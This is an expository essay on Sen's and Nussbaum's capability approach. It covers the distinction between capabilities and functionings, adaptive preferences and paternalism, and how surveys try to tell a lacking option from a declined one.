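# Capabilities rather than functionings as the target of development intervention

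## What capabilities and functionings are

The capability approach is a framework for judging how well people's lives are going and what public policy, especially development policy, should secure for them. It looks at what each person is able to do and be, whereas older approaches look at people's incomes or how satisfied they feel. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began it, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum built a theory of justice on it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, the approach defines poverty as a lack of capability and development as the expansion of capability. The United Nations Development Programme has used the idea to compare countries in its annual Human Development Reports.

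A functioning is something a person actually is or does, such as being well nourished or attending school. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person uses it. For example, a girl who lives forty kilometres from the nearest school lacks the capability to attend, even if the law opens schools to everyone.

### Origin

The idea dates from 22 May 1979, when Sen gave a Tanner Lecture on Human Values at Stanford University under the title *Equality of What?* (1979). Anyone who believes in equality has to say what should be equal, and Sen tested the leading answers on the case of a man with a physical disability who gets less happiness from an extra unit of income than other people do. Utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total happiness, would give him less money than able-bodied people because the money would produce more happiness if it went to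 them. The American philosopher John Rawls measured advantage by "primary goods" such as rights, income and the social bases of self-respect, and on that measure the disability would not change how much the man receives. A rule that equalised each person's total happiness would help him if he were miserable, but not if he were cheerful by temperament or expected his reward in the next life, even though he would still be unable to get about.

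Sen argued that these measures leave out whether a person can do certain basic things: move around, meet her nutritional needs, have clothes and shelter, and take part in the life of the community. He called these abilities "basic capabilities".

### From resource to functioning

The usual illustration is a bicycle, a good that has the property of providing transport. Basu and López-Calva (2002) point out in *Functionings and Capabilities* that one can establish that somebody owns a bicycle without knowing anything else about her, but one needs to know much more to say what she can achieve with it. Two people may own the same model, but if one of them has a disability, she may not be able to travel nearly as far.

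A conversion factor is a condition that affects how far a person can turn a resource into a functioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* classifies these factors as personal, sociopolitical or environmental. For cycling, personal factors include strong legs and knowing how to ride. A custom that keeps women off bicycles is a sociopolitical factor, and the state of the road is an environmental one.

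A woman can cycle to work if she has a bicycle, is physically able to ride it, has a decent road, and has neighbours who do not mind her cycling. She may also be able to walk or take the public bus. These options are part of her capability set, which is all the combinations of functionings (things a person is or does) that she could achieve. She lives out one of those combinations. If she takes the bus one morning, travelling by bus is her functioning, and cycling is a capability she is not using.

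How she feels about the journey matters only after all this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a person without legs might happen to find a bicycle delightful but would still lack transport. Happiness has a place in the framework because feeling happy is itself a functioning, but it is one among many.

Food works in the same way as the bicycle. *The Standard of Living*, a later set of Sen's Tanner Lectures, compares two people, the richer of whom eats more but is worse nourished because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Social conditions can have an equally large effect. The eighteenth-century economist Adam Smith remarked that a day labourer in the Europe of his time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Appearing in public without shame is the same capability in both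 societies, but it cost more in Smith's Europe. *The Concept of Development* (Sen, 1988) stresses that what people achieve also depends on resources they don't own, such as clinics and schools provided by the state.

### The chain in symbols

Sen gave the chain a mathematical form in 1985, which Basu and López-Calva set out step by step. Let x stand for a person's resources. Let f be a pattern of use, meaning one way in which she could turn those resources into a life, and let F be the collection of all the patterns open to her. Then

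b = f(x)

where b is her functioning vector, a list with one entry for each functioning. Sen's own version has an extra stage, b = f(c(x)), in which c converts goods into their characteristics: bread into calories, a bicycle into transport. Because c does not depend on who owns the goods, it can go inside f without loss. Everything peculiar to the person and her surroundings sits in F.

With her resources fixed at x, the combinations she could reach are

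P(x) = { b : b = f(x) for some f in F }

Usually she also has some say over which resources to acquire. If X is the collection of bundles she could command, which Sen calls her entitlements, then her capability set is

Q = { b : b = f(x) for some f in F and some x in X }

A pay rise enlarges X, the set of commodity bundles a person can choose from. A custom that stops women from riding bicycles doesn't change X, but it removes patterns of use from F, the set of ways a woman can use what she has. Her capability set, Q, therefore shrinks even though nobody has taken a bicycle away.

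A toy example shows why Q contains whole combinations and not single functionings. The woman's journey can be described by three entries, each 1 or 0, for whether she arrives on time, gets exercise and reads on the way. Cycling gives (1, 1, 0), the bus gives (1, 0, 1) and walking gives (0, 1, 0). She can get exercise and she can read, but (1, 1, 1) is not in her set, because no way of travelling offers both. A parent who could hold a job or look after a small child, but not both, faces the same limit with more at stake. If the woman injures her knee and can neither cycle nor walk far, her capability set shrinks to the single vector (1, 0, 1), but b stays the same if she was already taking the bus.

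Sen insists that the amount of freedom in Q depends on the quality of the alternatives as well as their number. Suppose x, y and z now stand for three ways of living, with x better than y and y better than z. A choice between x and z is then worth more than a choice between y and z. Similarly, a tenth brand of washing powder and the right to vote each add an option, but nobody would weigh them equally. Ranking lives requires a valuation function, v(b), that turns a functioning vector into a number. The passage of Sen's 1985 book *Commodities and Capabilities* that appears in *Sen on well being* (2011) treats valuing a life as a separate step from describing its vector, so two people can agree on what someone's life contains and still disagree about how good it is.

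In Sen's early writing, a person has one capability, which is the entire set of combinations of functionings open to them. Most later authors use the plural and match each functioning to its own capability, as Robeyns (2017) explains in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*. In her example, if her sister invites her on a trip and she prefers to stay at home, she has the capability to go but not the functioning. In the plural usage, a "capability" is one such opportunity and the "capability set" is the whole range of combinations.

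### Fasting and starving

Two people have eaten nothing for days and are undernourished to the same degree. One is poor and has no food. The other has food at home but is keeping a religious fast. Their functionings are identical in terms of nourishment, but their capability sets differ because only the second person could choose to eat.

Sen describes two ways to include this difference in an assessment. One is to consider the functioning and the capability set together, so that a judgement about someone's well-being depends on both what she chose and the options she had. The other is to describe the functioning more fully. Sen writes x/S for the "refined functioning" of doing x when one could have done anything in the set S. Under this description, fasting, or going hungry when one could eat, is a different functioning from going hungry because there is nothing to eat. The second method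 stays closer to what people actually do, but the analyst must still find out what S was.

### Nussbaum's three kinds of capability

Sen's formulas use the same term, F, for both a person's skills and her circumstances. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, separates them because a government may succeed with one and fail with the other.

Basic capabilities, in Nussbaum's terms, are the innate faculties that make later training possible, such as a newborn's capacity to learn to talk. Internal capabilities are a person's developed traits and abilities, including what she has learned, her health and her confidence. Nussbaum's running example is Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat, whose internal capabilities include her sewing and political skills. Combined capabilities are internal capabilities together with the political, social and economic conditions in which the person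 can actually choose to use them.

Free speech shows the difference between the last two. Many societies educate people well enough to speak their minds on politics, then repress them when they try. Those people have the internal capability for political speech but lack the combined one. Nussbaum also describes some Indian states that let anyone take part in politics but are terrible at delivering the health care and education that would enable people to do so. The poor there lack the internal capability, and therefore the combined one as well.

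Nussbaum does not claim that the line between internal and combined capabilities is sharp, since people mostly acquire an internal capability by exercising it and can lose it if they never get the chance. Robeyns objects to the term "internal capability" because it refers to only one ingredient of an opportunity, and she thinks "skills" or "character traits" would be plainer. Most other authors use "capability" to mean what Nussbaum calls a combined capability.

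"Basic capabilities" is the term most likely to confuse readers, because it has three meanings. Nussbaum uses it for a person's innate faculties. Sen first used it, in his 1979 lecture, for capabilities in general. In his later work it means the ability to reach a minimum level in a few crucial functionings, which is how most writers on poverty use it.

### Two projects

Sen and Nussbaum use the same concepts for different purposes. Sen mainly wants to compare whether people live better in one country than in another, or better now than twenty years ago, so he sets no general threshold and gives no fixed list of capabilities. He treats some, such as health and education, as especially important, but he objects to a list that philosophers draw up in advance because it would pre-empt the values people may come to hold and the democratic discussion that should help settle them. The Internet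 Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how some comparisons are possible without agreed weights. If four people value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health, they will all prefer two units of health and one of literacy to one unit of health and two of literacy.

Nussbaum wants a theory of basic justice, something that could ground a constitution, and she thinks such a theory has to commit itself on which capabilities count. Her answer is that a decent political order must bring every citizen up to a threshold, the minimum level that justice requires for everyone, in ten "central capabilities":

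1. Life: living to a normal age.
2. Bodily health, including reproductive health, food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safety from assault, and choice in sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought, informed by education and protected by freedom of expression and religion.
5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve and feel justified anger.
6. Practical reason: forming one's own idea of a good life and planning by it.
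7. Affiliation: living with others, and having the social conditions for self-respect.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play.
10. Control over one's environment, both political (taking part in government) and material (property and work on equal terms).

Nussbaum offers her list of capabilities as a proposal, and others may dispute any item on it. A surplus of one capability does not make up for a shortfall in another, so a citizen who is rich and healthy but forbidden to practise her religion still has a claim against her government. Nussbaum's project is less ambitious than Sen's in one respect, because her list sets only a minimum. She declines to give a complete account of what makes a life go well, since citizens with different religions and philosophies could not all accept one.

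Nussbaum's central demand is that governments secure capabilities rather than functionings. They must make sure that people can vote and can be healthy, but, with some exceptions, leave people to decide whether to use those capabilities.

### Adaptive preferences, paternalism and perfectionism

An adaptive preference is a preference shaped by deprivation or constraint, so that a person comes to want only what she can have. Sen's 1985 examples include the landless labourer on the edge of subsistence, the domestic servant who works round the clock and the housewife who has reconciled herself to her role. Someone in poor health may sincerely report that her health is fine. In a satisfaction survey, all of these people would report few problems.

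Paternalism means interfering with a person's liberty to prevent harm to that person, as when a government fines motorists for not wearing a seat belt. In *Capability Paternalism*, Claassen (2014) counts a capability theory as paternalist to the extent that it requires governments to promote particular functionings instead of the corresponding capabilities.

Perfectionism means basing policy on a particular view of the good life, even if the policy forces nobody to live by it. For example, a ministry might subsidise opera because it considers opera a worthier pastime than bingo. According to *Perfectionism and paternalism*, neither perfectionism nor paternalism implies the other, because the opera subsidy restricts no one's liberty and the seat-belt law rests on no ideal of how to live beyond wanting to keep motorists from injury.

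## Why aim at the option and not the outcome

Sen and Nussbaum argue that a government trying to improve people's lives should not, as a general rule, give them whatever they say they want, or decide what would be good for them and bring that about. They need a separate argument against each policy, because evidence that people misjudge their own situation counts against the first but seems, if anything, to favour the second.

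### Why not satisfy people's preferences

The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people near Calcutta in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 45.6 percent rated their own health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 percent of widows. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, took these figures from Sen, and course notes from Pomona College reproduce her account. The gap struck her because widows tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition, so one would expect them to complain more than widowers.

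Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, gives a general explanation for such answers. People who see no prospect of change learn to take pleasure in small mercies and limit their desires to what seems feasible, which spares them disappointment.

There are other possible explanations. The Pomona notes record a warning against taking such examples at face value, since the women may have had other priorities. They may also have been unwilling to complain to a stranger. The contrast relies on the general condition of widows, so it can't show how ill these particular women were. But whichever explanation is correct, if they were in poor health, an official who relied on reports of feeling unwell would have sent doctors to the wrong households.

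Sen also argues that low expectations help to cause the deprivation they conceal. He describes a household as two people who both gain by cooperating but have conflicting interests in how they divide the gains. The division depends on how each would fare if cooperation broke down, how much weight each gives to his or her own well-being, and how much each seems to contribute. Sen doesn't commit himself to a formula, but he starts from one by the mathematician John Nash. Suppose a couple have 10 units of food and each would have 2 if they parted. Nash's rule picks the division that maximises the product of their gains over that fallback:

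(w − 2)(h − 2), where w + h = 10

Here w is the wife's share and h is the husband's, and the rule gives them 5 each. If her fallback drops to 0 while his stays at 2, she gets 4 and he gets 6. Suppose she has also learned to value a unit of food for her husband as much as a unit for herself. Every division is then worth 10 to her, so she has no objection to one that leaves her hungry. A policy of satisfying both spouses' preferences would not change that division.

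Some scholars argued that if a rural Indian woman puts her family first and finds a question about her personal welfare unintelligible, perhaps the idea of personal welfare does not apply in her society. Sen replies that hunger and illness harm a person whether or not she has a concept for the harm. He points to survival, which does not depend on anyone's perceptions. India in the 1980s had about 93 women for every 100 men, while Africa had about 102. With the African ratio, India would have had roughly 30 million more women.

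### Why the remedy is an option

Letting officials choose the outcome for people with adaptive preferences could lead to coercion. A diagnosis of adaptive preferences gives officials the belief that people have a "true" self whose wishes differ from what they say. Robeyns's *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* recounts the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's warning that officials who believe this can coerce people in the name of justice or public health, claiming that those people would pursue the same goals if they were more enlightened.

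Adding an option is safer than compelling an outcome when an official may have misjudged why someone refuses help. Suppose an official thinks that a woman says she doesn't want medical care only because she has never been able to get it. If the official is right, a nearby clinic gives her the chance to change her mind. If she has her own reasons for staying away, she can still do so, and the official's mistake has mostly cost money, whereas compulsory treatment would have overridden a considered decision.

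Vasanti, the woman in Nussbaum's running example, stayed in an abusive marriage for years. As Nussbaum tells it, she seems to have thought abuse was painful and bad but part of women's lot. She eventually left, and she now has firm views about her bodily integrity and spends much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police. Nussbaum thinks that people's preferences usually shift toward the central capabilities, not away from them, much as people who have learned to read do not wish they hadn't.

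One biography can't establish that circumstances change what women believe they are owed, but studies of women's work give the idea some support. Sen cites Zarina Bhatty's 1980 study of women who made beedis, a crude kind of cigarette, in the Indian city of Allahabad. Most said their families treated them better because they contributed to the household's income, and a majority had more money to spend. Maria Mies's 1982 study of lace makers in Narsapur, also in India, found much less benefit. Those women produced for the world market, but they worked at home and saw their work as a supplement to their husbands'. Earning money apparently did little for women who did not see themselves as earners. The women in both studies were already working, so neither study can show what the option of a job alone would have done.

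Contentment without a particular functioning is not always a sign of adaptation. *Capabilities for All?* (Begon 2017) discusses asexual people, who feel no sexual desire, and autistic people who find social interaction difficult. Many of them consider their lives flourishing and resent offers of a cure. An official who treated their contentment as adaptation would make the mistake that Berlin feared, and would do much more damage by imposing the functioning than by offering it.

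### What a choice is worth

Options are useful as a precaution against error, but Sen and Nussbaum make the stronger claim that having a choice is valuable in itself, even when everyone knows what the person will choose.

Nussbaum contrasts this with a tradition in economics that values a set of options by the best use a person can make of it. If v(b) is the value of a life b and Q is a person's capability set, the value of the set on that view is

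V(Q) = the highest v(b) for any b in Q

A commuter can cycle, walk or catch the bus, and prefers the bus. If the council bans bicycles and closes the footpath, the value of the commuter's set of options as measured by its best member, V(Q), doesn't change, because the bus is still the best option. Anyone who thinks the commuter has lost something must value the set for more than its best member.

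Suppose a woman takes the bus when she could cycle or walk, and a ban then removes those alternatives. She still takes the bus, but now because she has no other way to travel. Sen's refined functionings describe what a person does partly by the alternatives she has, so they count the loss as a change in what she does. Religious fasting is a more serious case. A person can fast only if she could eat, so a government that left her without food would destroy the activity she values, even though she would still be eating nothing.

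Sen's household model suggests that an option can also improve what a person gets, even if she never uses it. This benefit doesn't depend on choice having value in itself. In the example of the couple dividing their food, the wife received 4 units when her fallback was 0. Suppose a change in the law lets her take a job that would support her at 2 units if the couple parted. Nash's rule now gives her 5, even if she never applies for the job. An assessor who counted only the jobs people held would miss the reason for her larger share.

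The claim about intrinsic value doesn't extend to every extra option. Nussbaum thinks that being able to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head has no claim to special protection, and she regards the capacity for cruelty as bad. She also concedes that capabilities would be "pointless and idle" if people slept through their lives. Anyone who sets a target therefore has to judge which functionings are worth making available. Formal methods of valuing option sets face the same difficulty.

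The economist Marc Fleurbaey instead concludes from refined functionings that an assessor could judge achievements, if the description of an achievement can include the alternatives. As Robeyns explains the proposal, the assessor would count the exercise of choice as one of the relevant functionings. This is attractive because achievements are easier to observe than opportunities, and because the assessor would still notice a person who had good options but ended up badly off, which a report on capability sets alone would not show.

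The proposal is hard to fault as a method of assessment, but it gives less help to an official who wants to require outcomes. If the official forces the fasting woman to eat, her nourishment improves, but she is now eating because she has no alternative, which by Fleurbaey's own method is a worse achievement than eating by choice. Counting choice as an achievement could also go too far. A policy that promoted choosing as a functioning would have to treat a nun's vow of obedience as a failure, because she exercises little choice afterwards. Begon argues that people should be free to use their control over their lives to adopt a way of life that involves little further choice.

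The philosopher G. A. Cohen complained that a focus on capability overlooks what goods do for people without their choosing anything. Food nourishes a baby, and clean water protects a family from cholera even if they have never heard of it. In these cases the good produces a valuable state directly, and "capability" seems the wrong name for what the person gains.

Part of the answer is that functionings need not be active. Nussbaum, replying to a critic who used the word "muscular", says that enjoying good health and lying peacefully in the grass are both functionings. That answers the charge that the approach values only exertion, but it doesn't show that the benefit of clean water comes from having a choice about it. A defender could say that the family would choose clean water if asked, but then the water is good for them because it gives them what they would want, and they still have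 no say. Cohen's point seems right for benefits of this kind. The sensible target for a water authority is clean water in every pipe, and offering each household a contaminated alternative for the sake of choice would be perverse.

### Respect for different ways of living

Nussbaum prefers capabilities mainly out of respect for people who disagree about how to live. She sees a "huge moral difference" between a policy that promotes health and one that promotes health capabilities, because only the second honours the person's choices. A city that pursues health capabilities might open clinics, make fresh food affordable and tell people what smoking does to them. A city that pursues health itself would also have a reason to penalise people who kept smoking.

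The argument is strongest for people whose choices follow from their beliefs about how to live. Begon mentions a celibate monk, who gives up sexual satisfaction for a spiritual life, and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's example of a man who would rather have help building a temple than enough to eat. Citizens of the same country will never agree on whether these are good choices, but they might agree that the monk should be celibate by choice and that the temple builder should have been able to eat.

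Richard Arneson, another philosopher, thinks governments should use their power to make people take up healthy lifestyles. His view reflects a more general objection, quoted by Begon, that if the quality of people's lives is what ultimately matters, "capability provision that in no way enhances anyone's life is pointless". For example, a swimming pool doesn't improve anyone's health if nobody uses it. Arneson adds that the capability approach requires society to give people help that they themselves regard as useless.

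Nussbaum answers that she and Sen disagree with Arneson because they place a high value on choice. That states the disagreement more than it settles it, since Arneson doesn't value choice so highly. Begon gives a fuller reply, arguing that Nussbaum's theory is ultimately concerned with what people have a claim to, and that a claim can be valid even if it never makes its holder better off. For example, a government that took the vote away from a woman who never votes would wrong her, even though her life might not change.

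The voting example is persuasive, but health is a harder case, and Nussbaum's position on it has changed. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), as Begon points out, she described health as a good with value "independent of choice" and thought government could reasonably take a stand on its importance that partly bypasses choice. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she rejected Arneson's view.

Arneson's argument is also stronger for people whose choices don't express a view of life. Robeyns cites psychological evidence that adults often choose by impulse or habit and harm their own interests without meaning to. Unlike the monk, a smoker who has tried five times to give up is not acting on a view of how to live. But Sen understands the relevant freedom as what a person can do given her internal limitations as well as external restraints, so an addicted smoker may not have the capability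 to stop, and a programme that helps her stop gives her an option she lacked. Arneson and Nussbaum could both support such a programme. They would still disagree about a smoker who understands the risks, could stop, and prefers to go on. Robeyns thinks a capability theorist can consistently take either side, depending on how much weight the theorist gives to protecting people from their own errors.

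### Responsibility for how one uses an option

Capabilities also seem the right target to people who think individuals should answer for their own decisions. On this view, Robeyns explains, justice requires that everyone have the same real opportunities, and each person is then responsible for what she makes of them. If two sisters could both have trained as nurses and one chose to surf instead, the state owes her no compensation for her lower income, whereas a government that aimed at equal outcomes would have to keep supplementing it.

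The argument depends on opportunities being equal, which is a demanding condition. On the usual definition, a person either has a capability or lacks it. Robeyns proposes that opportunities also differ in robustness, meaning how likely a person is to succeed if she tries. A man and a woman of equal talent may both be able to reach the top of a profession, but bias may make the woman less likely to succeed. If she tries and fails, it would be wrong to hold her responsible for the whole difference. The philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit make a related point about security. Two people may be equally well housed today, but if one of them could lose her home at any time, she is worse off even if she never loses it.

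Options also depend on what other people do. Robeyns describes two spouses, each of whom could hold a demanding job if the other looked after their small children. Considered separately, they have the same opportunity, but only one of them can use it. If the wife stays at home, an assessor might attribute her lower earnings to her choice, but Sen's account of the household suggests that she may have agreed because she had a weaker fallback or gave little weight to her own interests. Those facts, which also made her satisfaction a poor guide to her well-being, make her decision a poor reason to hold her responsible for earning less.

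Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility should have this role in a capability theory. Even if it should, it is difficult to apply because, as Robeyns notes, it is often impossible to find out why someone made a decision that left her worse off. Responsibility therefore supports the default less strongly than respect does. It can explain why a government need not equalise outcomes among people who had the same chances, but it does not justify officials in assuming that anyone who is badly off has declined a fair chance.

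### Whether the list already takes sides

A critic might agree that governments should offer options but object that somebody has to decide which ones. If Nussbaum lists play and sexual satisfaction because they are valuable functionings, her policy rests on a view of the good life, which makes it perfectionist even though it doesn't require anyone to pursue either.

Eric Nelson, whose objection Begon discusses, imagines several people who would refuse to endorse the list, including a celibate who thinks sexual satisfaction is sinful, a misanthrope who sees no value in company, and someone who shares Thomas Hobbes's view that laughter expresses vanity. Nelson complains that the celibate might have to pay for somebody else's Viagra. Claassen and Marcus Düwell add a "Humourless Warrior", who has no capacity for humour and enjoys physical aggression. They ask why he should fund other people's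 play when nobody protects his capability to fight.

Begon doesn't think these cases weaken Nussbaum's position much. A man who dislikes laughter can recognise that it matters in other people's lives, and taxpayers who respect each other as equals can fund pursuits they don't share. The Warrior has no claim to victims, because no one may use a capability in a way that pushes others below the threshold.

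Begon is more troubled by people who cannot perform a function on Nussbaum's list. A celibate monk has the opportunity for sexual satisfaction and declines it. An asexual person, as Begon describes asexuality, can take part in sex but can't get sexual satisfaction from it, so she lacks the opportunity. If a dignified life requires that opportunity, her life falls short. Offering her a treatment she may refuse is still insulting, because the reason for offering it is that she needs to be able to change. Begon calls this "expressive subordination", Nussbaum's phrase for publicly ranking some people below others.

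The reason for a policy matters here as much as its content. Begon compares two ways of explaining to an atheist why the state protects religious worship. The state could say that worship is an important human activity and that the opportunity for it is essential to any dignified life. Or it could say that worship is part of some reasonable ways of living, and that people who want to live that way should be able to. An atheist can accept the second explanation without conceding anything about the value of worship.

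Carter (2014), in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, traces the difficulty to a tension between two aims. Capability theorists emphasise capabilities to avoid paternalism, but return to functionings to avoid fetishism, the error of valuing a means while ignoring what it does for people. Carter finds that they move between three accounts of how capabilities relate to functionings, all paternalist to some degree. Even the least paternalist account, as Begon reports, requires a list of functionings to identify which capabilities matter.

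Carter thinks that only a fourth account, which recognises that freedom has value whatever a person uses it for, would remove every trace of paternalism. As Begon describes it, a government that followed this account would, as far as possible, give a disabled person cash to spend on any capability she liked rather than simply pay for an operation to help her walk.

Begon objects that people have a claim to particular capabilities, not to whichever ones they would prefer. Society may owe a disabled woman a range of health care, but it doesn't owe her the equivalent sum to buy a Stradivarius. Carter's solution also has a practical limit, because she could use cash to buy an operation or a violin but couldn't, on her own, buy a street without kerbs or neighbours who don't stare. Conversion factors like these often determine what she can do.

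Her own proposal keeps a list, but governments would secure control over central domains of life rather than, as Nussbaum proposes, opportunities for specific functionings. "Opportunities for sexual satisfaction" would become control over matters of sexual expression, which a religious conservative, a believer in free love and an asexual person could all value for different reasons. The change affects both what the state provides and how it justifies providing it. If the target is the capability to hear, a deaf person's main claim is to something like a cochlear implant. If the target is control over her sensory experience and her life more widely, the implant is one possibility among several, and she may also have a claim to an interpreter, education in a suitable medium and visible traffic signals.

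The proposal still relies on some value judgements. Begon admits that we can identify a domain only by reference to the valuable things people may do in it, and she would settle its contents by consulting people with varied needs and abilities. She also assumes that autonomy is valuable, which some religious conservatives would deny. She replies that any liberal theory must assume this, and that it doesn't require anyone to lead an autonomous life.

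The more serious problem is that control extends to choices most people would call harmful. Begon accepts that her view would allow a consenting adult to have a healthy limb removed, and she counts this as an advantage of a consistently liberal theory. Readers who find that conclusion intolerable have a reason to stay with Nussbaum, though they are then relying on a view about which uses of the body are good. For less extreme cases, Begon's version seems an improvement, because it meets the complaint about insult and lets planners test whether a programme helps people who want something other than the standard result.

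### What is left of the default

Robeyns concludes in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* that there are sound reasons to use only capabilities in some theories, only functionings in others, and a mixture in the rest. The choice depends on the purpose of the exercise, how rational one takes people to be, further moral principles such as neutrality between ways of life, and practical constraints. A statistician comparing two groups may have to measure achievements because there are no data on opportunities, but this doesn't commit her to requiring anyone to achieve them.

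There is therefore a presumption in favour of aiming at options, which other considerations can defeat. It applies to adults who can choose for themselves, and it is strongest where their choices mainly affect their own lives and reasonable people disagree about what is best. Robeyns points out that prioritising capabilities assumes people have enough agency to choose among them, which is why capability theorists agree on directly promoting infants' nourishment and health. The presumption also weakens where one person's capability depends on what others do. For example, a child's protection from measles requires enough other families to vaccinate. Claassen identifies five mechanisms through which protecting a capability can lead to promoting a functioning.

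Outside such cases, an official who wants to require the outcome has to explain why offering the option would not be enough. Showing that the outcome would be good for people does not justify requiring it, since Nussbaum could agree that health is good and still leave an adult free to neglect it.

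## Telling whether a person lacks an option or declines it

Surveys mostly record what people do, but policymakers who target capabilities need to know what people could do. Suppose a woman tells a census taker that she has no paid job. There may be no job she could take, or she may have turned one down because she would rather be at home. The census taker records the same answer in both cases. The Glasgow Centre for Population Health (2008) gives this problem as one reason researchers have seldom applied the capability approach to real populations.

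### What the best-known indices record

The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index combines life expectancy at birth, years of schooling and national income per head. Living long and going to school are functionings, and income is a resource, so none of the components is a capability. If young people in a country stopped going to university, the country's score would fall by the same amount whether the universities had closed or the students had lost interest.

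The global Multidimensional Poverty Index scores households on ten indicators, which cover nutrition, child deaths, years of schooling, school attendance and living conditions such as electricity, sanitation and drinking water. It counts people as poor if their household falls short on at least a third of the weighted indicators. The indicators measure achievements and possessions, so a household with an adult who is underweight from religious fasting gets the same mark for nutrition as one that can't afford food.

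For many purposes, treating a missing functioning as a missing capability does little harm, because hardly anyone chooses to lose a child or to drink dirty water. Hick, in *Inequality, disadvantage and the capability approach*, argues that the approach is a conceptual framework and not an empirical one, so an analyst who understands poverty as a lack of capability may still measure it with whatever data track capabilities best, even income. Hick also compared measures of material poverty with seven other kinds of deprivation, including poor health, bad housing and low autonomy. The two sets of measures identified very different individuals but largely the same vulnerable groups. A ministry may therefore be able to use a proxy to identify which groups need help, even if the proxy is a bad guide to whether a particular woman has a choice.

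### Asking people what they could do

Researchers can ask people about their opportunities directly, using capability questionnaires. Health economists in Britain developed the ICECAP family of questionnaires to evaluate health and social care. The version for adults has five questions, on stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment, each with four possible answers. The answers describe what a respondent is able to have. On attachment, she chooses between statements that she can have a lot of love, friendship and support, quite a lot, a little, or none. A hermit with devoted relatives could truthfully choose the top answer. Paul Anand and colleagues developed a more detailed set of over 60 indicators, based on Nussbaum's ten central capabilities.

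A respondent can only report the options she believes she has, and people who have adapted to deprivation may overrate their options. Burchardt, Evans and Holder (2010), in *Measuring Inequality*, tried to address this problem with several linked questions. They divided autonomy into three components, each with its own barriers. Conditioned expectations (also called adaptive preferences) hinder reflection on one's situation. Passivity or coercion hinders taking part in decisions or willingly delegating them. Structural constraints or lack of information keep people from having a wide range of good options.

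In a pilot survey, Burchardt and colleagues asked 1,071 people in Britain whether they felt free to form or maintain a relationship of their choosing, whether they would feel able to leave one that made them unhappy, and how important an improvement would be to them. Eighty-eight people, or 8 percent, answered "rarely", "almost never" or "never" to at least one of the first two questions. The team classed 20 of these people as possible cases of conditioned expectations because they said that an improvement was not important to them.

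Those answers show only that adaptation is possible. A woman who has resigned herself to a bad marriage would give them, but so might a happily married woman who knows she could not afford to live alone. Among people who reported a lack of freedom, 23 percent saw no need for improvement, compared with 31 percent of the whole sample, so contentment was no more common among them. Wanting an improvement is ambiguous too. In the interviews that preceded the pilot, some single people said they wanted one because they would have liked a partner, though nobody was preventing most of them from having one. The questions are good for finding people to interview further, but they can't establish whether someone has adapted.

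### Inferring an option from an outcome

A woman who cycles to work must be able to cycle to work, because the life b that she leads is always one of the lives in her capability set Q. Her cycling doesn't show what alternatives she had. Hick recalls a 1992 comparison of welfare states by Jane Lewis, who described Swedish women as "forced" into the labour market because the benefits system assumed that they would have jobs. Employment figures would show that Swedish women could work, but not whether they could afford to stay at home with their children.

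When someone lacks a functioning, the inference is harder. *Capability Deprivation*, a chapter by Hick and Burchardt from which *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* quotes, asks analysts to state which of three situations they think they are in:

- **The outcome reveals the capability.** Nobody chooses to be assaulted, so if one group suffers more assaults than another, its members are less able to live in safety.
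- **Preferences may play a part, but policy can set them aside.** A few people like a cold house. If every home on one estate is much colder than homes elsewhere, a council can still reasonably assume that the tenants can't heat them.
- **More evidence is needed.** Some people who have no paid job want one and others don't, and the employment rate alone does not show how many there are of each.

The heating and employment examples illustrate the scheme, and analysts may disagree about where a case belongs. It helps to consider what the council will do with the answer. A wrong assumption about tenants' preferences does little harm if the council plans to offer a heating grant that they may refuse, but it should find out who prefers a cold home before requiring tenants to keep their homes at a certain temperature.

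Robeyns (2003), in *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality*, proposes treating a gap in functionings between groups, such as women and men, as a gap in capabilities unless someone can give a plausible reason why one group would choose differently from the same options. This assumes that preferences have the same distribution in both groups, as she states in a passage reproduced in Pomona College's *Capabilities and Gender Inequality* (2017). She puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies that assumption, and allows for revising the conclusion as evidence comes in.

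Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the assumption. Let c be the share of a group who have an option, and u the share of those people who use it. The share who exhibit the functioning is

r = c × u

Suppose that 72 percent of the men in a town have paid jobs and 24 percent of the women do. If four-fifths of both the men and the women who could work choose to, then 90 percent of the men have the option but only 30 percent of the women do. If instead only two-fifths of the women who could work choose to, then 60 percent of the women have the option. The employment rates are consistent with both estimates for women. Under Robeyns's rule, we assume 30 percent until someone gives a good reason to believe it is 60.

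The Pomona notes suggest that one such reason might be that women, who seem to have better social relationships than men, rationally prefer a life with those relationships to a demanding job. But the notes add that anyone who argues this must show that women face that choice. If the real alternatives are a career and looking after their children, the quality of their friendships does not explain the gap.

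### When a group's preferences have adapted

Suppose a survey in the same town finds that women are much less interested in paid work than men. An analyst could treat this as the plausible reason that the rule requires, and conclude that 60 percent of the women have the option. But women who have never been able to get a decent job may have stopped wanting one, in which case the analyst would be using an effect of the missing option as evidence that the option exists.

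Robeyns anticipates this mistake, arguing that what women choose now, when good jobs are scarcer for them than for men, does not show what they would choose if they had the same opportunities. Her reply rules out the analyst's argument, but it also makes the exception hard to use, because nobody can observe preferences under conditions that don't yet exist. The nearest substitute is to change the conditions for some people and see what they do.

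Adaptation can also conceal a gap in functionings, so that the rule cannot detect it. In a 1944 survey of widowed people near Calcutta, far more men than women rated their health as poor. An analyst who applied the rule to those answers would conclude that the widowers lacked the capability for health and the widows had it. The rule is safer with functionings that other people can check, such as body weight or survival.

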